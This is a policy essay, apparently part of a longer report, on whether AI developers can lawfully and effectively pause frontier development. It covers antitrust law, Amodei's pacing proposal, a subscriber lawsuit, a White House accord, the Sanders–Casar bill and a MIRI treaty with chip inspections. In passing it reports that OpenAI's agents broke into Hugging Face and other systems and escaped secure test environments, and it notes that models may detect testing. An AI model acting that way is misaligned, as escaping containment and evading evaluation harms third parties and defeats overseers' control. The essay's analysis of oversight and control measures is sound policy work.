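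Pausing is harder for the rivals of the company whose model failed the test. A rival two weeks from a release has to stop because of another company's result. It will be tempted to argue that its own model isn't similar to the one that failed, and somebody has to settle that dispute quickly.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme, which differ in what obliges a company to stop. Felstead, an antitrust researcher, assesses the legal risk of each.

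| Version | Why a company would stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Its own contract with an auditor that tests every company's models | Uncertain |
| Pausing agreement | A contract with its rivals, with outside testers | High |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation | None |

In the auditor's version, each developer promises the auditor that it will stop if another company's model fails. One firm's test result therefore limits what its rivals can sell, even though the developers sign nothing with each other. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would at least give the companies a respectable argument in court.

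METR, the nonprofit evaluator, already has people or agreements in place at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each company whether the other had stopped. But neither company has promised to stop if the other's model fails an evaluation.

### Why a working pause looks like a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the companies' reasons. The usual examples are fixing prices, dividing up customers and limiting output.

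If three cement makers each agree to shut a kiln, cement becomes scarce and more expensive. An agreement among three AI developers to each stop training a model likewise leaves customers with less than competition would have given them. The developers may have much better motives, but a court applying the per se rule wouldn't consider motives.

Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, argues that the features that would make a pause work also help to prove that it is illegal. A plaintiff suing over a suspected cartel may have to infer an agreement from indirect evidence, but in an effective pause the companies have committed themselves to stop, and a plaintiff can produce that commitment. The notices they send one another show rivals discussing unreleased products. Inspection reports record what each company promised, and penalties suggest that they all regarded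 the promises as binding. In the two-company game, the penalty and the inspectors keep the pause stable. A company that dropped both to reduce its legal risk would have to rely on trust, which doesn't work on its own.

OpenAI's charter shows how easily one company's promise can become an agreement between competitors. The company says that if a careful, safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but Felstead points out that the other project would presumably have to accept the assistance, which would create an agreement. The charter doesn't say which projects would qualify, so nobody can yet test this in court.

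A court might decline to apply the per se rule to a pause. Judges have done so when they had little experience with a type of agreement, or when an industry couldn't function without some restraint on competition. Sports teams, for example, have to agree on rules before they can sell games. AI developers could fairly claim that no court has seen an agreement like theirs.

The companies would then face *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, in which the Supreme Court rejected much the same argument as the one for a pause. The society's code of ethics prohibited engineers from bidding against one another on price, and the society argued that such competition would lead to poor engineering and endanger the public. The Court called this a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition generally produces better results, so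 the engineers couldn't defend the ban by arguing that competition was bad for their industry.

Felstead accepts that AI may be different, because its worst risks are catastrophic and mostly threaten people who aren't customers. A court might view a monitored pause more favorably if it begins only after a failed test. But a badly designed bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so harm to third parties doesn't set AI apart as clearly as developers would like.

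A company's lawyers may advise against a pause even if they expect to win in court. They would have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and further class actions. State attorneys general can also sue, even if federal officials disagree.

### Changing the law without excusing cartels

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests several ways to reduce the antitrust risk. One is for Congress to amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. The act guarantees certain joint research projects a rule-of-reason analysis and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it currently excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead would allow such restrictions if they responded to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, and were public, temporary and open to review.

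Another model is a 2015 law that lets companies share information about cyberattacks without breaching antitrust law. A similar exemption for AI would make it legally safer for a developer to warn its rivals about a failed test, but it wouldn't protect the companies if they all agreed to stop work in response.

The executive branch could act without Congress. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and have since opened a public inquiry into the subject. In new guidelines, they could explain when they would judge a pause under the rule of reason. Companies could also ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which it gives its view of a particular plan.

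These executive remedies are much easier to adopt than a statute, but they offer less protection. They indicate how federal enforcers expect to act, but customers and states can still sue. Reliable protection has to come from Congress, so companies that hoped to avoid the long wait for legislation would still need a statute.

Felstead opposes Congress giving AI companies a broad exemption from antitrust law. The industry depends on a few powerful suppliers, and developers could use safety as an excuse for ordinary collusion. In his 2025 paper, he imagines two companies agreeing on a minimum price for their safest models to fund safety research. This would be price fixing even if they spent the money well. Under a broad exemption, customers would have to trust companies that profit from high prices to say which agreements were really about safety. A narrow exemption with outside testers and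 an expiry date would be much harder to abuse.

### From the 2023 letter to Amodei's essay

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk, but no laboratory paused. Felstead attributes this to the race between companies, since none could be confident that the others would pause too.

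Amodei has a different explanation, at least for himself. According to *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026), he didn't think slowing down made much sense in 2023, because the models couldn't yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. In terms of the game, he didn't value a joint pause at 3. If other executives agreed with him, even perfect verification wouldn't have produced a pause, because they didn't want one.

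Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that recursive self-improvement could arrive sooner than most institutions were prepared for. By June 2026 the company was saying that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Under the conditions Felstead quotes, several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had. The companies would also need to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

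These conditions are sensible, but the Council on Foreign Relations described the result as an extremely complex process of AI arms control. Anthropic also gave up nothing by making the offer at the time, because nobody could meet the conditions. Rivals did learn from it that one company would prefer a joint pause to a race, which slightly raises the p in Askell's formula.

On 12 September 2026, three days after an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that companies might lose control of their systems, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents showed what might go wrong. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if companies used the time well. But he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training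 or technical progress" (The Business Times, *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*).

His next step after embedded evaluators was for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He acknowledged that some of this would be "legally challenging" (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He asked the US government to mediate, or at least to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations.

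His main rivals replied within a day. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that companies should pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. The Indian Express's *Should frontier AI development slow down?* reports that he added on 13 September that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before starting work. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, thought the direction was right but the details needed work.

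Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding a model makes it harder for criminals to misuse, but it leaves out a large part of Amodei's plan, because the developer can still use the model to build a more capable successor, one of the two things that had alarmed Amodei. Musk also favours letting competitors examine one another's models before release, which might catch security flaws but would show each company what its rivals were about to sell.

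Altman made a specific commitment on evaluators, but none of these replies named a training run that would stop or a date for a joint slowdown. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and President Trump's opposition. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

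In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected to letting the industry police itself at all. He agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it now wanted to slow. A slowdown that keeps every company in its current position benefits the leader most, so rivals would have reason to examine the terms closely even if Amodei is sincere.

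### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after the essay appeared, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in northern California. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. They claim that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and that this makes a subscription worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs say the agreement began to take shape with the employees' statement in July, but they date most of it to 12 September, when the executives replied to Amodei.

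The plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to hold back together, which they call a "shortcut", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead lawyer says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between powerful companies control its safety.

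The plaintiffs' case is probably weakest on whether there was an agreement at all. Felstead notes that courts don't treat rivals as conspirators merely because each one watches the others and acts accordingly. Four executives publicly supported the same idea without setting any terms, which is some way short of a contract to stop. If the companies had agreed on dates, inspections and penalties, both the plaintiffs' case and the pause itself would be much stronger.

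The suit could still discourage cooperation. Suppose 10 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a slowdown made the service 5 per cent less valuable for a year. Each subscriber would have lost $12, or $120 million in total, and antitrust law would triple the damages to $360 million. These companies could afford that, but they would also have to hand over internal messages about their plans and prepare for the next suit.

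Private lawsuits need very little coordination, which is their main attraction as a way to make developers pay for harm. The same feature works against safety when companies agree to pause, because one subscriber with a lawyer can challenge a pause that needs the consent of every important developer.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred name for AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, under the accord companies that train or deploy frontier models should monitor them for dangerous capabilities and make sure they don't break into other people's systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an outside auditor should check again, and an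 independent board committee should make sure any problems get fixed. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

The accord was easy to adopt partly because it requires little. It doesn't pause development or limit its pace. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the accord has no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. Trump called it "morally binding". In the two-company game, racing remains the better choice when the penalty is zero, however good the auditors are, though a company that cares about its reputation might still lose something if they caught it.

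Askell and colleagues compare two older examples of self-regulation. American nuclear operators run an institute that inspects power plants and spreads good practice, while chemical companies have a programme called Responsible Care. The nuclear institute has the better reputation, possibly because a government regulator monitors its work and can punish operators. The accord has no such regulator behind it, although according to its text, turning the commitments into law may eventually make sense.

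The accord also doesn't solve the antitrust problem, because it creates no legal requirement to pause. A company that pauses because a statute requires it isn't conspiring with anyone, but if the accord's signatories used their regular meetings to agree on a slowdown, a plaintiff could argue that they had done so voluntarily.

### What companies stopped on their own

Companies have slowed some work without an agreement. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused training of GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks after its agents behaved in alarming ways. OpenAI's largest planned training run was reportedly still on hold in mid-September. On 26 September, Fortune reported a second pause in training after OpenAI's agents again escaped from a secure test environment.

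In November, Anthropic delayed pre-training, adopted a 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones, and postponed the general release of some advanced models because they didn't meet its standards, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said the company would extend the pre-training delay if its safety and security work wasn't ready by January.

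| Step | What it cost the company | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first pause on GPT-6 Astra | A little over two weeks of training | The model's release to a limited group of users afterwards |
| Anthropic's pre-training delay | At least six weeks, and the work of more than 100 staff moved to safety projects | Smaller research projects |
| Anthropic's postponed releases | Sales of the models it held back | Sales of models already on the market |
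| Anthropic's delay in fully deploying one model internally | Some of the help it would have given staff | Limited internal use and testing |
| Anthropic's 14-day rule | Two weeks of research help from each new frontier model | Research with older models, and other uses of the new one |

The six-week delay is the largest burden that can be clearly measured. If a rival is three months behind and doesn't slow down, Anthropic gives up nearly half its lead. Mathur reports that Chinese developers are generally six to 12 months behind the American ones, so the same delay takes a smaller share of Anthropic's lead over them.

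The 14-day rule is much less of a burden. If Anthropic trained four frontier models in a year, it would keep its newest model out of this research for 56 days in total, and the previous model would still be available. According to IANS, the rule is meant to give researchers time to examine a model before it helps build the next one. Two weeks may be enough to notice an obvious fault but is unlikely to be enough to find a subtle one, especially if the model can detect when people are testing it.

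The simple game predicts that nobody will pause alone. These delays happened anyway, partly because they were short. The payoff of 0 for a lone pauser assumes that the company loses the race, but a company that stops for six weeks may not lose it. A developer can also benefit from the work it does in the meantime. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems and built restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. A company would want to do much of this work whatever its rivals did.

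Such reasons support a pause only while the company thinks it can tolerate the delay. Anthropic argued in June that a pause by one company alone would mostly change which company was in front. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Anthropic encourages others to race towards superintelligence by racing itself, even if its good practices also spread. Another delay is easier for Anthropic if a rival copies the six-week one, and harder to justify if the rival uses those weeks to catch up.

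## Pauses imposed by law or treaty

Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), around the time Anthropic was delaying work on its next model. A federal statute could have stopped both companies on the same day. Neither would have had to trust the other, and there would have been no antitrust problem because both would have been obeying Congress instead of an agreement between themselves.

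A US statute can't bind developers in China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Amodei says the American lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. If the United States had a nine-month lead and paused for a year, Chinese developers would catch up in month nine and have three months to pull ahead.

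The arithmetic assumes that Chinese developers can lead as fast as they can follow, which is doubtful, because a follower can copy methods that others have shown to work. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei does, particularly in the ability to advance the frontier. A short American pause may therefore reduce that lead by less than the arithmetic suggests, but a pause lasting years would still need China's cooperation.

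### A ban and a waiting period

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced AI development (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The pause would last until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. The agency would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence. People who broke the law could spend up to 20 years in prison. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means the state dissolves them.

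*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence as either a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity or any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The second definition is much wider. Amodei wrote in November that AI was surpassing human capabilities "in domain after domain", so a prosecutor could plausibly argue that models already on sale meet it. If the sponsors don't want to ban those models, they will need to narrow the second definition.

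Amodei's proposed waiting period is far less drastic. Congress would bar the use of a new frontier model in research on its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend that period.

| | Sanders–Casar bill | Amodei's waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| What stops | Superintelligence, permanently, and other advanced development until rules exist | Using a new frontier model to improve later ones |
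| What carries on | Use of existing models that fall outside the definition | Training, and research with older models |
| Who enforces it | A new cabinet-level agency, with criminal penalties | A qualified agency |
| When it ends | The pause ends when the agency is ready, but the ban has no end date | After 60 to 90 days, unless the agency extends it |

Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control. The comparison works because the wait has a larger effect the faster the process gets. The table below assumes that each model builds the next one and can't start until its wait is over.

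| Days a model needs to build its successor | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 73 | 19.2 | 3.8 |

A 90-day wait allows only about four generations a year, however fast the models become, while Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow up to 26. But a wait doesn't limit how much each generation improves, and four very large improvements a year could still be too many. A developer could also keep using the previous model during the wait, so the effect would be smaller than the table shows.

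### Complaints from both sides

Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks the proposed waits are too short and would let companies get dangerously close to full recursive self-improvement. Common Dreams (2026) quotes him alongside Casar, who wants a ban, and Sanders, who compares slowing down to easing off the accelerator on the way to a cliff.

Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, object to judging models case by case. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model might become, so official approval could make a reckless company look safe. This is a serious problem for the testing in Amodei's plan. It matters less for the waiting period, because an agency can count 90 days without understanding the model, and more for the Sanders–Casar bill, because somebody has to decide which models are superintelligent.

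Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the Institute for Law & AI, agrees with much of Amodei's essay but doubts that Anthropic will support it in practice. The only federal bill the company's lobbyists had promoted was an industry draft that would have preempted some state laws and let the government block a model only when catastrophe was imminent. Amodei has promised to make legislation one of his top priorities.

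Other critics think the government would have too much power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, complains that Amodei talks at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects large companies to write the rules and shut out everyone else. His complaint about officials applies even more to the Sanders–Casar agency, which could hold up the whole industry by writing its rules slowly.

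Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) notes that in 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company withheld its full GPT-2 model for fear of spam and fake news. GPT-2 now looks primitive, and nothing terrible followed. The episode is a fair warning against trusting predictions. The current case for slowing down starts from a real break-in at Hugging Face, but that break-in did little economic damage, and the claim that a later one would be far worse is still a prediction.

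When Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported the announcement, it was unclear how much support the ban would get in Congress. The waiting period has better prospects, partly because the draft SAFE AI Act would already let officials limit how fast models improve. But both measures need the same approval, and President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" in September.

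### What a treaty would limit

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. They drafted a treaty to prevent the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades. The restrictions would end only when the danger had passed, which might mean that researchers had built a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

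The treaty is open to every country, but only the United States and China must agree before it can work. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that acts by consensus, and each could veto decisions by the technical body that runs the inspections. Scher and colleagues keep this group small so that it can change the rules quickly. For urgent changes, the head of the technical body could lower a threshold alone, but only for 30 days.

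The thresholds use the number of arithmetic operations in training.

| Kind of training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| From 10^22 to 10^24 | Approval needed, and only listed techniques allowed |
| Above 10^24 | Banned |
| More than 10^23 of further training on a model older than the treaty | Banned |

The 10^24 limit is a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. By mid-2025 developers had already trained 50 to 100 models above it. People could keep using those models, since many are free to download and nobody could recall them, but further training would be limited. Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. The treaty made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

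Governments may find the rules for the middle band harder to accept than the ban. Before a company in the United States or China could train a medium-sized model, it would have to report all its training code and data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector, both physically present, would then have to approve the training in writing. The inspectors couldn't take data away, but Scher and colleagues admit that secrets might leak during inspections.

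The treaty handles the problem of defining superintelligence better than the Sanders–Casar summary does. It defines superintelligence as a system able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but presumes that anyone who trains above the computing limits without permission is trying to build one. Inspectors would therefore only have to show how much computing a training run used, not what the model would have become.

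In the United States, a formal treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate. If every senator voted, the incoming Democratic majority would need 11 Republicans, as many as it would need to override a veto. The president would also have to support the treaty. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but the next president can drop them just as easily.

### Finding the chips and watching them

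Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which few companies can make, so the treaty starts with the chips. Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips into facilities it had declared to the inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect hardly any individuals.

Scher and colleagues chose the number 16 to fit the training limits. With optimistic settings, 16 H100s can do about 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 operations in a week but need two years to reach 10^24. Someone hiding one small cluster could therefore do some unapproved training, but the banned kind would be very slow.

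Governments would update their lists of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Even a broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. Data centres with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and intelligence agencies can probably find data centres a tenth that size. To find the rest, police would have to check sales records and interview technicians. That should work when a company is hiding chips from its government, but it should work much less well when the government itself is hiding them.

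Once inspectors have found the chips, they also need to know how the chips are being used. Keep the Future Human, a campaign site, describes chips that allow only a set amount of training before they need new permission, and training methods that produce cryptographic proof of the code, data and computing used. Scher and colleagues think chips secure enough to resist a government might take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would need continuing physical access.

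Governments have usually preferred to ban things they can detect. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* gives the example of the 1963 test ban treaty, which outlawed nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because nobody could detect underground tests from a distance. From outside, a data centre whose models are improving their successor looks the same as one whose models are answering users' questions. The MIRI treaty is therefore easier to check than Amodei's waiting period, although it is much stricter, because an inspector can count chips but needs access to a company's internal work to know what its models are doing. Embedded evaluators could have that access in San Francisco, but placing them in Beijing would require China's agreement.

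### Better algorithms and automated researchers

More efficient training would weaken a treaty's limits on computing, as it does licensing thresholds. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today could fit under the 10^24 limit in a little over four years. At the fivefold rate implied by Ball's figure, it would take less than three. Efficiency can also improve in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven.

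The MIRI treaty therefore bans research that would make general-purpose models more capable or help people evade inspection. Scher and colleagues say they dislike restricting research and would keep the ban as narrow as possible. They think inspectors could enforce it because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and officials could interview them and protect whistleblowers.

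This argument was more convincing in 2025 than it is now. Inspectors can interview a researcher but can't count the AI agents working for her, and Freedom Bunker reports that Claude already writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. Scher and colleagues had already warned that once AI could do much of the research, a treaty would have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones, which would be more invasive. AI is now speeding up its own development, so their treaty probably needs those controls already.

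Computing power is still concentrated enough for inspectors to find most of it, so compliance with a treaty signed soon would be easier to check than compliance with one signed in 2030. However, the treaty drafted in 2025 would no longer be enough.

### How the odds multiply

Suppose a pause fails if any party breaks it, and each party complies with probability p, independently of the others. With n parties, the pause holds with probability p^n. The middle column below uses p = 0.9.

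| Parties | Chance that all comply | What p must be for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 59% | 97.9% |
| 10 | 35% | 99.0% |

A pause that depends on ten parties, each 90 per cent reliable, will probably fail. This supports MIRI's decision to start with two countries. But the pause would also have to restrain other countries. Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States and China paused without stopping anyone else, the next closest country would catch up within a couple of years.

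A longer pause is also less likely to hold. If each country has a 90 per cent chance of complying in any given year, two countries have only a 12 per cent chance of both complying for ten years.

The formula understates the chance of success in some ways. Countries don't decide independently, and if inspectors would expose any cheating, the same inspections deter all of them at once. A pause may also survive a small breach. If a ten-party pause can tolerate one defector, perhaps because the others notice and stop it in time, the chance of success rises from 35 to 74 per cent. But one breach can also lead to others, because it gives the remaining countries a reason to abandon the treaty.

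### What Barrett's theory adds

The value of p depends on the treaty. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that because no world government can make a country keep its promises, a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each member does better by staying in than by leaving. In his models, few countries tend to join when cooperation would achieve a lot, because each also gains a lot by letting the others do the work. Treaties that everyone signs tend to require little more than countries would have done anyway.

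Barrett's solution is to change what countries gain by joining. Suppose a country would earn $20 billion a year by staying outside an AI treaty, but loses $3 billion for each member that refuses to sell it chips. If six other countries have joined, it loses $18 billion and is still better off outside, so the hard part is getting to seven members. Once seven have joined, staying outside would lose it $21 billion, so it joins too, and the next country faces a still larger loss.

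The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members could not trade the chemicals with countries that stayed outside the treaty. It took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it, so no country had to act alone. A fund later helped poorer countries pay for substitutes. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

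The MIRI treaty uses the same kind of pressure. A country that refused to sign could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and might also face economic sanctions. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, which should make the threat credible. However, its disputed status complicates any treaty that includes China. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

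If trade pressure failed, members could use other means to "disrupt, slow, or impede" a project. Scher and colleagues don't specify these means, but they want chips gathered in places where they would be easier to disable. A threat of sabotage might deter a small country, but carrying it out against a country with nuclear weapons would be far more dangerous.

The comparison with the Montreal Protocol is discouraging in other respects. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, while an AI company has no comparable substitute for a more capable model. The ozone treaty could also survive cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical were rising again, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell, and the ozone layer kept recovering. If a single secret project could build a superintelligence, one violation might be enough to defeat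 a pause. Barrett's methods can raise p, possibly by a lot, but an AI treaty needs p to be much higher than Montreal did.

### Amodei's four levels and the price of a deal

Amodei would begin with much less than a pause. His September plan describes four levels of agreement with China, which LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* lists. The least demanding is a ban on certain dangerous uses, such as designing biological weapons. The others are testing before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and a pause by both countries if the risks became too high.

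This order makes sense because it reduces adoption cost. Neither government wants terrorists to have biological weapons, so each gives up almost nothing by accepting a ban on helping them. Each further level requires more trust and larger concessions. Scher and colleagues also propose stages, starting with measures to build confidence and make each side's work more visible, and they note that arms control has usually developed this way.

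Amodei calls agreement on a full pause "unlikely" (TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). In February he had said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did, and in January Hassabis had said he would support a pause on similar terms (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined. The answer would show whether Amodei objects to any pause or only to one without China.

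While seeking a deal, Amodei would keep American export controls on chips and crack down on distillation, in which one developer trains a model on another's outputs. LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) argues that this combination can't work. Better algorithms are China's best chance of catching up while it is short of chips, and AI models can help find them. If China accepted a speed limit on that research while the United States kept restricting its access to chips, it would give up that chance and stay behind permanently. China would therefore refuse the deal.

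LawAI proposes that the United States keep restricting chips for now, because the restrictions give it something to bargain with. If China then agreed to limits on recursive self-improvement, it would get access to the world's chips on equal terms. LawAI compares this trade to Cold War treaties that gave the United States and the Soviet Union roughly equal numbers of weapons, which both could accept because neither would dominate the other.

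In Barrett's terms, LawAI has found a benefit that would make China want to stay in. But China could break a speed limit overnight, while the United States couldn't take back chips it had already sold. Selling the chips in small batches would help, as would chips that stop working without renewed permission, if somebody can build them. Even then, many Americans would see deliberately giving up their country's lead as a defeat.

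The New Indian Express uses a game-theory model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to argue that Amodei should say less about chips and more about sharing evidence of accidents with Beijing. In one version of the race they model, the leader would pause but the follower would use the time to catch up. Convincing the follower that an AI catastrophe would do it great harm solves this problem, but restricting its chips does not.

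### What the two governments have agreed

China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts that Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026. During a Chinese state visit that September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

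The hotline is probably more useful than it sounds. It was easy to agree on because it restricts nobody, and it could give Chinese officials the kind of evidence that would change their minds if the Leuven model is right. But neither the hotline nor the 2024 agreement limits what a company may train, so the two countries have not yet completed even the lowest of Amodei's levels.

Neither government sounded eager to go further in September. Trump replied to Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called Amodei's plan an attempt to "curb China's AI development" and preserve American dominance. The criticism had some basis, since the plan includes tighter controls on China. Trump and Bessent described the race in terms that make a deal harder, because the more the winner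 stands to gain, the less reason either side has to stop.

### Whether a pause would help if everyone joined

A pause would delay the benefits of AI along with the dangers. Amodei gives the example of his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If, to take an invented figure, more advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a one-year pause would mean a million more deaths. With eight billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than one in 8,000. Scher and colleagues note that many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10 per cent, and argue that even a risk that size would justify a long halt. They would also exempt uses they consider safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, so a halt would delay fewer of the benefits.

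That calculation assumes that a pause reduces the risk, and Robin Hanson, who proposed foom liability, has given reasons to doubt it. In *Why Not Wait on AI Risk?* (2022), he argued that most work on controlling AI should wait until people know what the dangerous systems look like, so time gained before then is mostly wasted. Amodei makes a similar point about 2023, but thinks today's models are an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into what can go wrong. Hanson's argument is therefore stronger against the 2023 letter than against a pause now. Scher and colleagues add that nobody can predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so a government that waits for certainty may act too late.

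In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson argued that companies and their customers bear most of the harm when an AI system misbehaves, which gives them good reason to keep testing it. This is true of a chatbot that annoys its users, but much less true of agents that hack a stranger's computers, as OpenAI's did.

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, raised a different problem in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). If a pause stops large training runs while companies keep buying chips and improving algorithms, they can leap ahead when it ends, and society would have less time to adapt than under steady progress. This is a good argument against a short pause on training alone. The MIRI treaty addresses part of this problem by restricting research and tracking every new chip, but those provisions also make it so intrusive.

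The intrusiveness worries people who would otherwise like a slower pace. Blaze Media fears that foreign governments, which the US Constitution doesn't bind, would use an international AI body to restrict what AI systems may output. Scher and colleagues accept that inspectors and lists of researchers could help an authoritarian government, but argue that it would be far worse for one to ten people to control a superintelligence, which might happen without a treaty. This argument will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but others will mostly see a treaty that gives two governments a veto over what everyone else may build.

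## The instruments compared on two cases and combined

Two extreme cases are useful for comparing liability, licensing and pauses, because most AI risks lie somewhere between them. The first is a break-in at a health statistics website in Australia in June 2026. Nobody would negotiate a treaty with China over such an incident. The second, hypothetical for now, is the loss of control of a superintelligence, after which nobody could collect damages.

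### The Medicare breach

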